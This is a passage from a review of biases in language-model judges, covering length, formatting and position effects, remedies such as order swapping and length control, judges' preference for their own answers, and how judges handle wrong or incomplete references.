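Earlier work also found that the quality gap matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap and only weakly on prompt length. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found a weaker effect when a model compared scientific papers. The model's verdicts were slightly more consistent when the papers' review scores differed more. The effect may have been small because the researchers had already chosen papers of clearly different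 quality.

### Length

In 2023 and 2024, several studies found that GPT-4 favoured the longer of two answers of comparable quality, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts. A model could therefore win more comparisons just by writing longer answers.

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether judges still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, found that some judges strongly preferred longer answers. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and got very different results for them.

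#### Correlations on natural pairs

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers to each MT-Bench question. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, at least with a standard pairwise prompt.

A correlation between answer length and a judge's choices can reflect differences in quality as well as a preference for length. Even an unbiased judge will choose longer answers more often if the better answers in a dataset tend to be longer. If the better answers tend to be shorter, a judge's preference for quality can offset its preference for length and leave a correlation near zero.

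The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, but all 21 judges were below that. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their results aren't independent, but the way the study combined the two orders could also be responsible. If verdicts were recorded by position and the length difference kept the same sign after the swap, a preference for longer answers would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two would tend to cancel out. The paper doesn't specify how it combined the orders, so the result is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

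#### Pairs with added filler

Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions and then expand each answer without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges compared the two versions between April and June 2025. A judge's length score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

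| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Steps, criteria and order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. The score was slightly positive with the other two prompts. Length bias therefore seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model.

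In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by their actual length, so they are a valid test of a preference for length but not for filler. The scores for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still large enough to show that these judges tended to choose longer answers.

Another 25 pairs tested longer answers whose extra length added information. Each pair had a full answer of about 485 words and a version cut to about 40% of that length. All five judges preferred the full answer in at least 88% of pairs. A judge that simply preferred length would do the same, so this result is informative only alongside the padding test. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually chose the full answer but showed no clear preference for padding, at least with the plain prompt. The other three judges preferred the longer answer in both tests.

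#### More information and more words

Extra length can be useful when it adds information. For most readers, an answer about boiling an egg is better if it gives times for both soft and firm yolks than if it gives only the soft-yolk time. Repeating the question before answering adds no information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis which found that longer answers won more often mainly because they contained more information.

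Judges may favor the more informative answer even when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that grade answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above guessing. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, so the judges may have been relying almost entirely on informativeness.

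Length bias probably also depends on the strength of the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges in the Qwen3 and MiniMax families had less position and length bias, but still had some.

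### Formatting

Soumik also tested whether judges favour Markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same content once in Markdown and once in plain prose, and the five judges compared each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for plain prose.

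Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 on preference for formatted answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. A judge that never calls a tie would score +0.76 if it chose the formatted answer 88% of the time.

These scores are much higher than the position scores in the same study, which were all 0.04 or less. But the two tests are hard to compare because the position test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily notice and call a tie. Position bias is more visible when the answers are close but different. When Soumik swapped the order of 400 MT-Bench pairs and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%. Formatting may well have a larger effect than position, but the first study doesn't establish how much larger.

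Some of the preference for formatting may be reasonable, since a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the Markdown version of answers to math questions, but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0, respectively. Each subject had ten questions.

People seem to prefer Markdown too, but less strongly. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely.

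*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) has much more data on human preferences, from a French website where visitors vote between two models' answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the model and other formatting. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Headings and lists had smaller effects. The first model won 49.94% of the contests that had a winner, so the votes showed no position bias.

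These are associations, so answers with more bold text may also have been better in other ways. They also make it hard to decide how much of a judge's preference for formatting counts as bias. A judge used to predict what users like should favour formatting about as much as they do, but one used to find the correct answer shouldn't favour it at all.

### What the remedies can and cannot do

#### Swapping the order

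A developer can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the verdicts, so that no candidate gains from having its answers come first more often. Assigning the order at random has the same effect on average and needs half as many judgments, but individual verdicts still depend on the order.

Averaging doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart. In the illustration, its accuracy on the closest pairs stays at 55%. If the developer instead accepts a verdict only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, the judge gives a verdict on 47% of those pairs, and 60% of those verdicts are correct. The remaining 53% of pairs become ties.

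These ties can raise or lower a judge's score, depending on whether the labels include ties. On MT-Bench, people had called 24% of Soumik's 400 pairs a tie, and swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human labels from 63.5% to 68.2%. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially attractive, so ties counted as wrong. Swapping therefore lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%, although the judges hadn't become worse at recognising good answers.

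#### Controlling for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length after the judge has given its verdicts. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares each candidate model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. The correction fits a statistical model to the verdicts, with a term for the difference in length, and uses it to estimate how often the candidate would win if the lengths were equal.

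Suppose a candidate wins 60% of comparisons, or log-odds of about 0.41. If the statistical model attributes 0.3 of this to length, the remaining 0.11 gives a corrected win rate of about 53%.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is a gain in predicting preferences, not necessarily correctness, because the Arena rankings come from votes.

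The length correction can also remove some of the credit a candidate has earned for writing longer answers that contain more useful facts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* argues that verdicts alone cannot show how much of the preference for length is bias. The corrected score therefore depends on an assumption, and testing it requires human labels or pairs of answers that differ only in length.

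#### Instructions and plain text

Telling a judge to ignore style is easy, but the judge may not follow the instruction. It may also wrongly attribute its preference for a formatted answer to the content. Soumik recommends either giving this instruction or putting all answers into the same format before judging, but the published comparisons test more general prompts.

Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the formatting score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Part of that gain may come from Claude calling fewer ties, as it did on MT-Bench, but reasoning also gives a judge a chance to find an error it would otherwise miss.

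Giving the judge a list of criteria that included accuracy and completeness helped much less, and the judge still had to work out which answer was accurate. The list left Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement on MT-Bench unchanged and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%.

Criteria can still make verdicts more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, inconsistency between the two answer orders fell by 16.1%. The shared rubric presumably kept the judges from changing their standards between pairs.

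Converting every answer to plain text is more reliable than instructing the judge to ignore formatting, because it leaves no formatting to influence the judge. But it also removes tables and headings that may help a reader, so it suits tests of correctness better than tests of usefulness.

#### Removing a bias without adding knowledge

*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test in which reward models chose between correct and incorrect answers to grade-school math problems. The table shows their accuracy before and after researchers removed the effect of length from the models.

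| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |

The two larger models had been biased against verbose answers. They gained much accuracy when the correct answer was verbose and lost almost no accuracy when it was concise, so they evidently had other ways to recognise a correct solution.

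DeBERTa, the weakest model, had favoured verbose answers. After the change, its accuracy fell to about 46% in both cases, slightly worse than guessing. If the change had only cancelled this preference, accuracy should have settled between the two original figures, at about 67%. DeBERTa apparently had no way of choosing correct answers that didn't depend on length.

The same limit applies to prompted judges. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013 on MT-Bench, but it was right on 69.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Qwen 3 8B was right on 64.5% and changed its verdict on 36.7% when the answers were swapped. Counting those changes as ties would leave it with the correct verdict on about 46% of pairs, the wrong one on 17% and no verdict on 37%. Swapping the answers identifies many pairs on which Qwen 3 8B has no stable preference, but a person or another system still has to work out which answer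 is correct.

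## Preference for the judge's own answers

When a judge compares its own answer with another model's, it often votes for its own. Its answer may be better, or the judge may have made a mistake while answering and repeated it while judging. The judge may also favour its own writing, and would then choose its answer even over an equally good one from another model. Only this last case is self-preference in the strict sense, but the vote looks the same in all three.

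Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 50% correctly, with independent errors. Only the judge is right on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of questions, and only the weaker model is right on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. When exactly one answer is correct, a judge that always picked the correct answer would therefore pick its own 80% of the time without any bias.

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong. But a judge that guesses because it can't solve the question will still choose its own wrong answer half the time, and a judge that repeats its mistake will choose it nearly every time. For the same reason, the finance study by Krumdick and colleagues, in which judges accepted their own wrong answers, doesn't prove favouritism.

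### How the debate began

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between news summaries. When two of the models judged the same pair of summaries, one written by each, each model's average confidence in its own summary added up to more than 100% across the two. A difference in quality can't explain this, because only one summary in a pair can be better.

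The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Training that changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries also changed how strongly they favoured them, in the same direction.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were better. When models chose their own wrong answers, it was mostly on questions they were bad at answering. Guessing or repeated mistakes would also produce this pattern.

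### The matched wrong-answer control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem:

1. Find questions that the judge answered incorrectly and an opponent answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the opponent's answer, and record the probability of a vote for the replacement.
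4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over the questions.

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

A judge that guesses gives each wrong answer 50%, so its excess is zero. For tasks without an answer key, such as translation, other language models decided which answer was worse.

For example, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave 62.0% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 42.7% to other models' wrong answers, an excess of 19.3 points. Most of its vote for its own wrong answers therefore did not depend on who wrote the answers.

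The researchers published 54 such results, mostly for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 judges from 2024. The table averages them by task.

| Task | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess, in points | Results with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 48% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |
| Reading comprehension | 33% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| Competition math | 39% | +2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Short programs | 33% | +4.4 | 7 of 11 |
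| Translation | 32% | +4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| General instructions | 38% | +6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 49% | +6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Truthfulness | 35% | +11.0 | 3 of 3 |

The excess is significant in 28 of the 54 results, while chance alone would produce at most about three. Some of the larger judges had a considerable excess, including Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU (23.3 points) and Qwen2.5-72B on math (20.0 points).

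The large negative figure for news summaries doesn't show that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased against their own summaries. The replacement summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4. Both the original and the replacement had lost to the opponent's summary, but the replacement may have lost by a smaller margin.

#### What the 89.6% figure means

The paper describes its main figure, 89.6%, in two different ways. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference that the results that remain significant cover, while in the introduction it is the average share that the judges' uncertainty accounts for.

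The results support the introduction. For each judge and task, the paper reports how far the excess falls below the original vote share, as a percentage of that share. This fall averages 89.6% over the 50 results that don't involve news summaries and about 93.5% over all 54. The figure therefore measures the part of the vote share that disappears under the control.

The reported percentage is also easy to misread as a fall in bias. The original figure is a share of votes, which would be 50% for an unbiased judge that guesses. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the reported fall of 68.9% is 42.7 divided by 62.0. An average of 89.6% means judges gave another model's wrong answer about nine tenths of the vote share they gave their own. Over the same 50 results, the average shares were about 34% for the other model's answer and 39% for the judge's own, a difference of roughly five points.

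### Repeated mistakes under the control

The control removes the effect of guessing but not the effect of repeated mistakes. Suppose the correct option is A, the judge answered C, and the replacement answer is D. If the judge arrives at C again while judging, it will vote for its own answer but not for the replacement, even if authorship has no effect on its vote.

To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues also ran the comparison using only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. On math, code and exam questions combined, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. It was zero or negative for the other eight judges.

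This is the study's best evidence that some judges favour their own writing, because repeating the final answer would help both wrong answers equally. However, a judge may find its own faulty argument more convincing because it would make the same faulty step again. The exact sizes of these preferences are also uncertain. For Gemma 2 27B, the excess in this check is −6.8 points with all replacements included, but the main results for the same three tasks average +3.6.

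Reasoning before the verdict could reduce the problem or make it worse, since a judge that solves the question again may find its mistake or repeat it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that long reasoning reduced harmful votes, but Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence limited. In Roytburg and colleagues' results, step-by-step reasoning lowered the excess in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU. On math, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of questions, so these changes are approximate.

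### Criteria with definite answers

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether objective criteria prevent self-preference. Twelve judges had to decide whether programs passed particular tests, without running the programs. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, where 1 means no difference.

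On a second benchmark, the criteria were simple instructions such as using no commas. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.5, not significantly different from 1. A judge's tendency to repeat its own mistakes would explain this contrast well. A model that has misunderstood a programming problem will probably misunderstand it again when judging, but it can check for commas without solving a problem.

The ratio of 20 also overstates the effect of authorship. GPT-5 was one of the strongest models in the study, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger candidates' errors are harder to catch. GPT-5 was also 97% accurate on these tests, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and any ratio with that low rate as its denominator will be large.

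On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of judgment, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave scores.

### Comparing the judge with other judges

Researchers can also test for self-preference by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges compared answers from several model families. The Qwen 2.5 judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available votes and the other families' answers 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. But judges from the other families gave Qwen answers 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support was only 7.6 points.

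The Yi 1.5 judge looked unbiased because it gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others about 50%. But judges from the other families gave Yi answers only 42.1%, so the Yi judge's extra support for its own family was also 7.6 points. The apparent bias mostly reflected the quality of each family's answers.

Judges from all four 2024 model families tested gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 points of extra support, although no judge saw its own answers. This may be partly because judges favour familiar text. On average, they assigned tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

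#### Medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The table compares the rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven models gave them, where 1 is best. The rank columns are derived from the study's published averages.

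| Model | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. These differences are hard to compare between judges because some had less room to rise. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so the most it could raise its own answers was about one place, which is how much it raised them.

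GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a strict judge marks down other models' answers even more than its own.

Each comparison concerns the same answer, so the answer's quality alone can't create the difference. Repeated mistakes can create it, since a model that recommends the wrong dose will probably approve of that dose when judging. Differences in taste can also create it, if a model that values cautious advice both writes it and rewards it. The doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a judge ranked its own answers too high or the other judges ranked them too low.

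### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 disfavoured them and 3 were close to neutral. This seems to contradict the medical study.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by two other models. For the baseline, the researchers designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

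| Judge | Chose own answer both times | Baseline | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. If the designated answer is as likely to be the longer one as the shorter one, a preference for length cancels out in the baseline, which is then half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that prefers long answers will then appear to favour itself if it writes long answers and to disfavour itself if it writes short ones.

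A score near zero also doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on only about 1.4% of the baseline pairs, so it almost never had a stable preference. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent on about 21%. Its negative score could mean it preferred other models' answers, or that it was even less consistent when one of the answers was its own.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score is harder to dismiss, because the model was consistent on about 84% of the baseline pairs. If it was about as consistent on pairs that included its own answer, it chose the other model's answer both times in roughly 65% of those pairs.

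#### How both results can be true

Yang and colleagues' measure depends on whether a judge prefers its own answer to another model's, while the medical study's depends on whether a judge ranks its own answer higher than other judges do. A judge can be biased by the second measure even if it usually prefers other models' answers. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own medical answers below those of most rivals, picking them in only 19% of comparisons, but still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

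If all judges favour longer answers, that preference will affect the two measures differently. In Yang and colleagues' test, a model that writes short answers will lose many votes, including its own. In the medical study, the other judges will also mark those short answers down, so the effect largely cancels out.

The studies also used different models and tasks, and the 20-model study relied on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers were equal in quality. When three people grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, many of which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. Some of the pairs treated as equal were therefore probably unequal, and a judge that preferred the better answer in those pairs would look biased.

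Yang and colleagues had four judges that strongly favoured their own answers choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Taking each judge's majority choice as its verdict reduced the judges' bias by 31.5% on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised the bias slightly.

### Hidden names and explicit labels

Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. They compared rankings of the same answers to 200 medical questions with and without the names. A judge's own answers had an average advantage of 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so showing the names slightly reduced the bias.

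*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from a plainer label. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. In a test with selections of matched quality, the average score was about 4.9 for selections labeled in the prompt as the judge's own and 4.5 for those labeled as another language model's. The true source made almost no difference, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

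The two results are compatible. A judge shown the name "Claude Opus 5" has to recognize it as its own name, which is unnecessary when the judge is told that a selection is its own. Names also carry reputations. The tasks differed too, since the medical judges ranked eight answers together while the others scored one selection at a time.

When the story test was run without labels, judges had no wording to recognise and no correct answer to get wrong. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points across eight judges, leaving out two that gave almost everything the same scores. With all ten included, the estimate was 0.18 points, but the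 average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let it vary between judges.

This is some evidence that taste alone doesn't make judges favour their own work, since the models had chosen the ideas they considered most useful. It fits better with explanations based on familiar wording and repeated mistakes. But the average may hide real differences, because the effect varied considerably between judges.

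### Checking by a different model family

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it favors the writing or because it makes the same mistake itself. The reason hardly matters to someone who wants correct answers, since both reduce the gain in accuracy that Lu and colleagues measured. That gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a candidate is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points over the candidate's 60%. If the judge repeats many of the candidate's mistakes and accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the share is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28), or 66%, a gain of only 6 points.

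The 2024 and 2025 judges in the study generally helped least when judging their own answers, more when judging answers from related models, and most when judging answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from other families.

One reason may be that newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model would then find few new mistakes, because most of those left are ones it already missed.

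Part of the advantage of checking across families probably comes from which models wrote the answers. When a strong judge checks other families' answers, many come from weaker models, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. The judge's own answers leave less room for improvement.

The gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar, even across families, though similar models may also be similar in strength. Coming from different companies may therefore be weak evidence that two models are independent, especially since many models share training data or learn from one another's outputs, as Pombal and colleagues note.

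## Giving the judge a reference, tools or other judges

When a judge can't work out an answer itself, a developer can give it a reference (the correct answer), let it search the web or run code, or combine its verdicts with those of other judges. A reference is the most direct help. In the finance study by Krumdick and colleagues, it greatly improved grading on questions the judges had missed. A reference only works if it is right and the judge follows it.

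### When a judge overrules the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judges would follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For a question about goalkeepers, for example, they replaced "Gianluigi Buffon" with either "Jens Lehmann", another goalkeeper, or "Joyce John II", the answer to an unrelated question. The judges were supposed to grade against the reference they were given, so when it was "Joyce John II", they should have accepted that answer and rejected "Gianluigi Buffon".

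The table shows accuracy on one of the datasets, a set of science questions, before and after the swap.

| Judge | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

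GPT-4o probably scored 49.8% by rejecting most answers rather than by guessing, with true answers rejected because they differed from the reference and matching answers rejected because they contradicted its own knowledge. Half of the answers matched the wrong reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge would score close to zero. Llama's 36.2% means that it accepted true answers about 28 percentage points more often than answers that matched the reference.

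GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B followed the reference much better, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not have the same effect. GPT-4o's drop in accuracy grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with unrelated references and shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. A more forceful instruction reduced the drop with unrelated references from 48.7 to 34.1 points.

These judges overruled references on questions they could answer. Lee and colleagues also tested each judge on questions it had got wrong, using either the correct answer or the judge's own wrong answer as the reference. Grading accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, so the judges had little trouble following a correct reference that contradicted their own mistake. This agrees with the finance study. A likely reason is that a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The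 judges also followed swapped references more readily on facts that change often, about which models tend to be less accurate.

#### When overruling is right

A judge can be wrong to overrule a reference that looks false to it. The champion may have changed since the judge was trained, or the reference may follow a convention the judge doesn't know, as with the loan-to-value question in the finance study. But references are sometimes wrong, as were 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench, and a judge that follows a wrong reference will reject correct answers. Lee and colleagues count every overruled reference as an error, because they define a correct answer as one that matches the reference.

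Suppose a judge is confidently wrong on 5% of questions and always trusts itself over the reference when it is confident. If 2% of 1,000 references are wrong, it can fix at most 20 and will overrule about 49 correct ones. If 15 in 40 are wrong, it can fix up to 375 and will overrule about 31 correct ones. Overruling therefore helps only when the references are wrong more often than the judge is confidently wrong. A developer who doesn't know which error rate is higher can have the judge grade against the reference and report suspected errors separately, as the human annotators did in the finance study.

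### When a judge follows the wrong text

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure in judges that check the inputs an agent gives to its tools. In one example, an agent arranging a rental car gave a tool the correct vehicle ID from an earlier search result. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of that result, which did not include the ID, and all four rejected the input.

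The researchers built 257 tasks in which the correct value was in a list with seven wrong ones. They put the correct entry either near the top or past the point where the judge's copy ended, then measured how often a judge scored a correct value above an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. Depending on the judge, this happened 92% to nearly 100% of the time when the correct entry was visible and 40% to 49% of the time when it was hidden. In the hidden version, judges scored the correct value above the one wrong value visible in both versions only 27% to 40% of the time, so they preferred the wrong value they could see.

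GPT-4o could reject a false scientific claim because it had learned the true one, but no judge has learned a vehicle ID in advance, so it can only compare the ID with the text it is given. The judges in this test also had little chance to reason, because two were Qwen models with thinking turned off and the other two output only a probability.

Showing three of the judges the full record brought the figure back to at least 98%. Ma and colleagues also had a separate model read the full record and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the agent's proposed value. Giving judges this reference worked equally well, and it also helped when nothing was missing from the record. Judges often rejected a correct default setting that the user hadn't mentioned, even though the tool's description stated it. On 142 such defaults, repeating the description changed the acceptance rate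 by at most 6 points, but a written reference raised it to between 73% and 88%. The researchers had picked those 142 because the reference listed the default as the expected value, so the result is better evidence that judges follow a reference than that the references were reliable.

It matters that the model writing the reference can't see the proposed value. When the researchers instead searched the record for that value and showed the judges the surrounding passages, three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values. Searching for a value finds text that agrees with it, whether or not it is right.

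### References that leave out correct answers

A correct reference can still cause errors when a question has more than one right answer. If the task is to name a river in France and the reference is "Loire", a judge that only compares answers with the reference will reject "Seine".

In Feng and colleagues' test of 624 answers, a judge given only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct, while a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

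Their remedy accepts answers that match a reference and checks most of the others against Wikipedia passages. The search uses only the question, so the candidate's answer can't steer it. The researchers tried this on 998 new answers, of which people labelled 400, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. The average error on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. On incorrect answers it was 0.073, compared with 0.027. (For yes-or-no verdicts, these figures are simply the share of mistakes.)

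With the extra evidence, the judge accepted more correct answers but also more wrong ones. At these error rates, the extra evidence reduces the total error only if more than about 28% of the candidate's answers are correct. For a candidate below that level, the plain reference would produce fewer errors.

### Search and code execution

Tools can help when nobody has written a reference. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with and without tools. Its system first decides which tools suit an answer. One tool splits the answer into separate facts and looks each one up on the web, another runs code, and a third uses code to check calculations. The judge then sees the results and picks the better answer.

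| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
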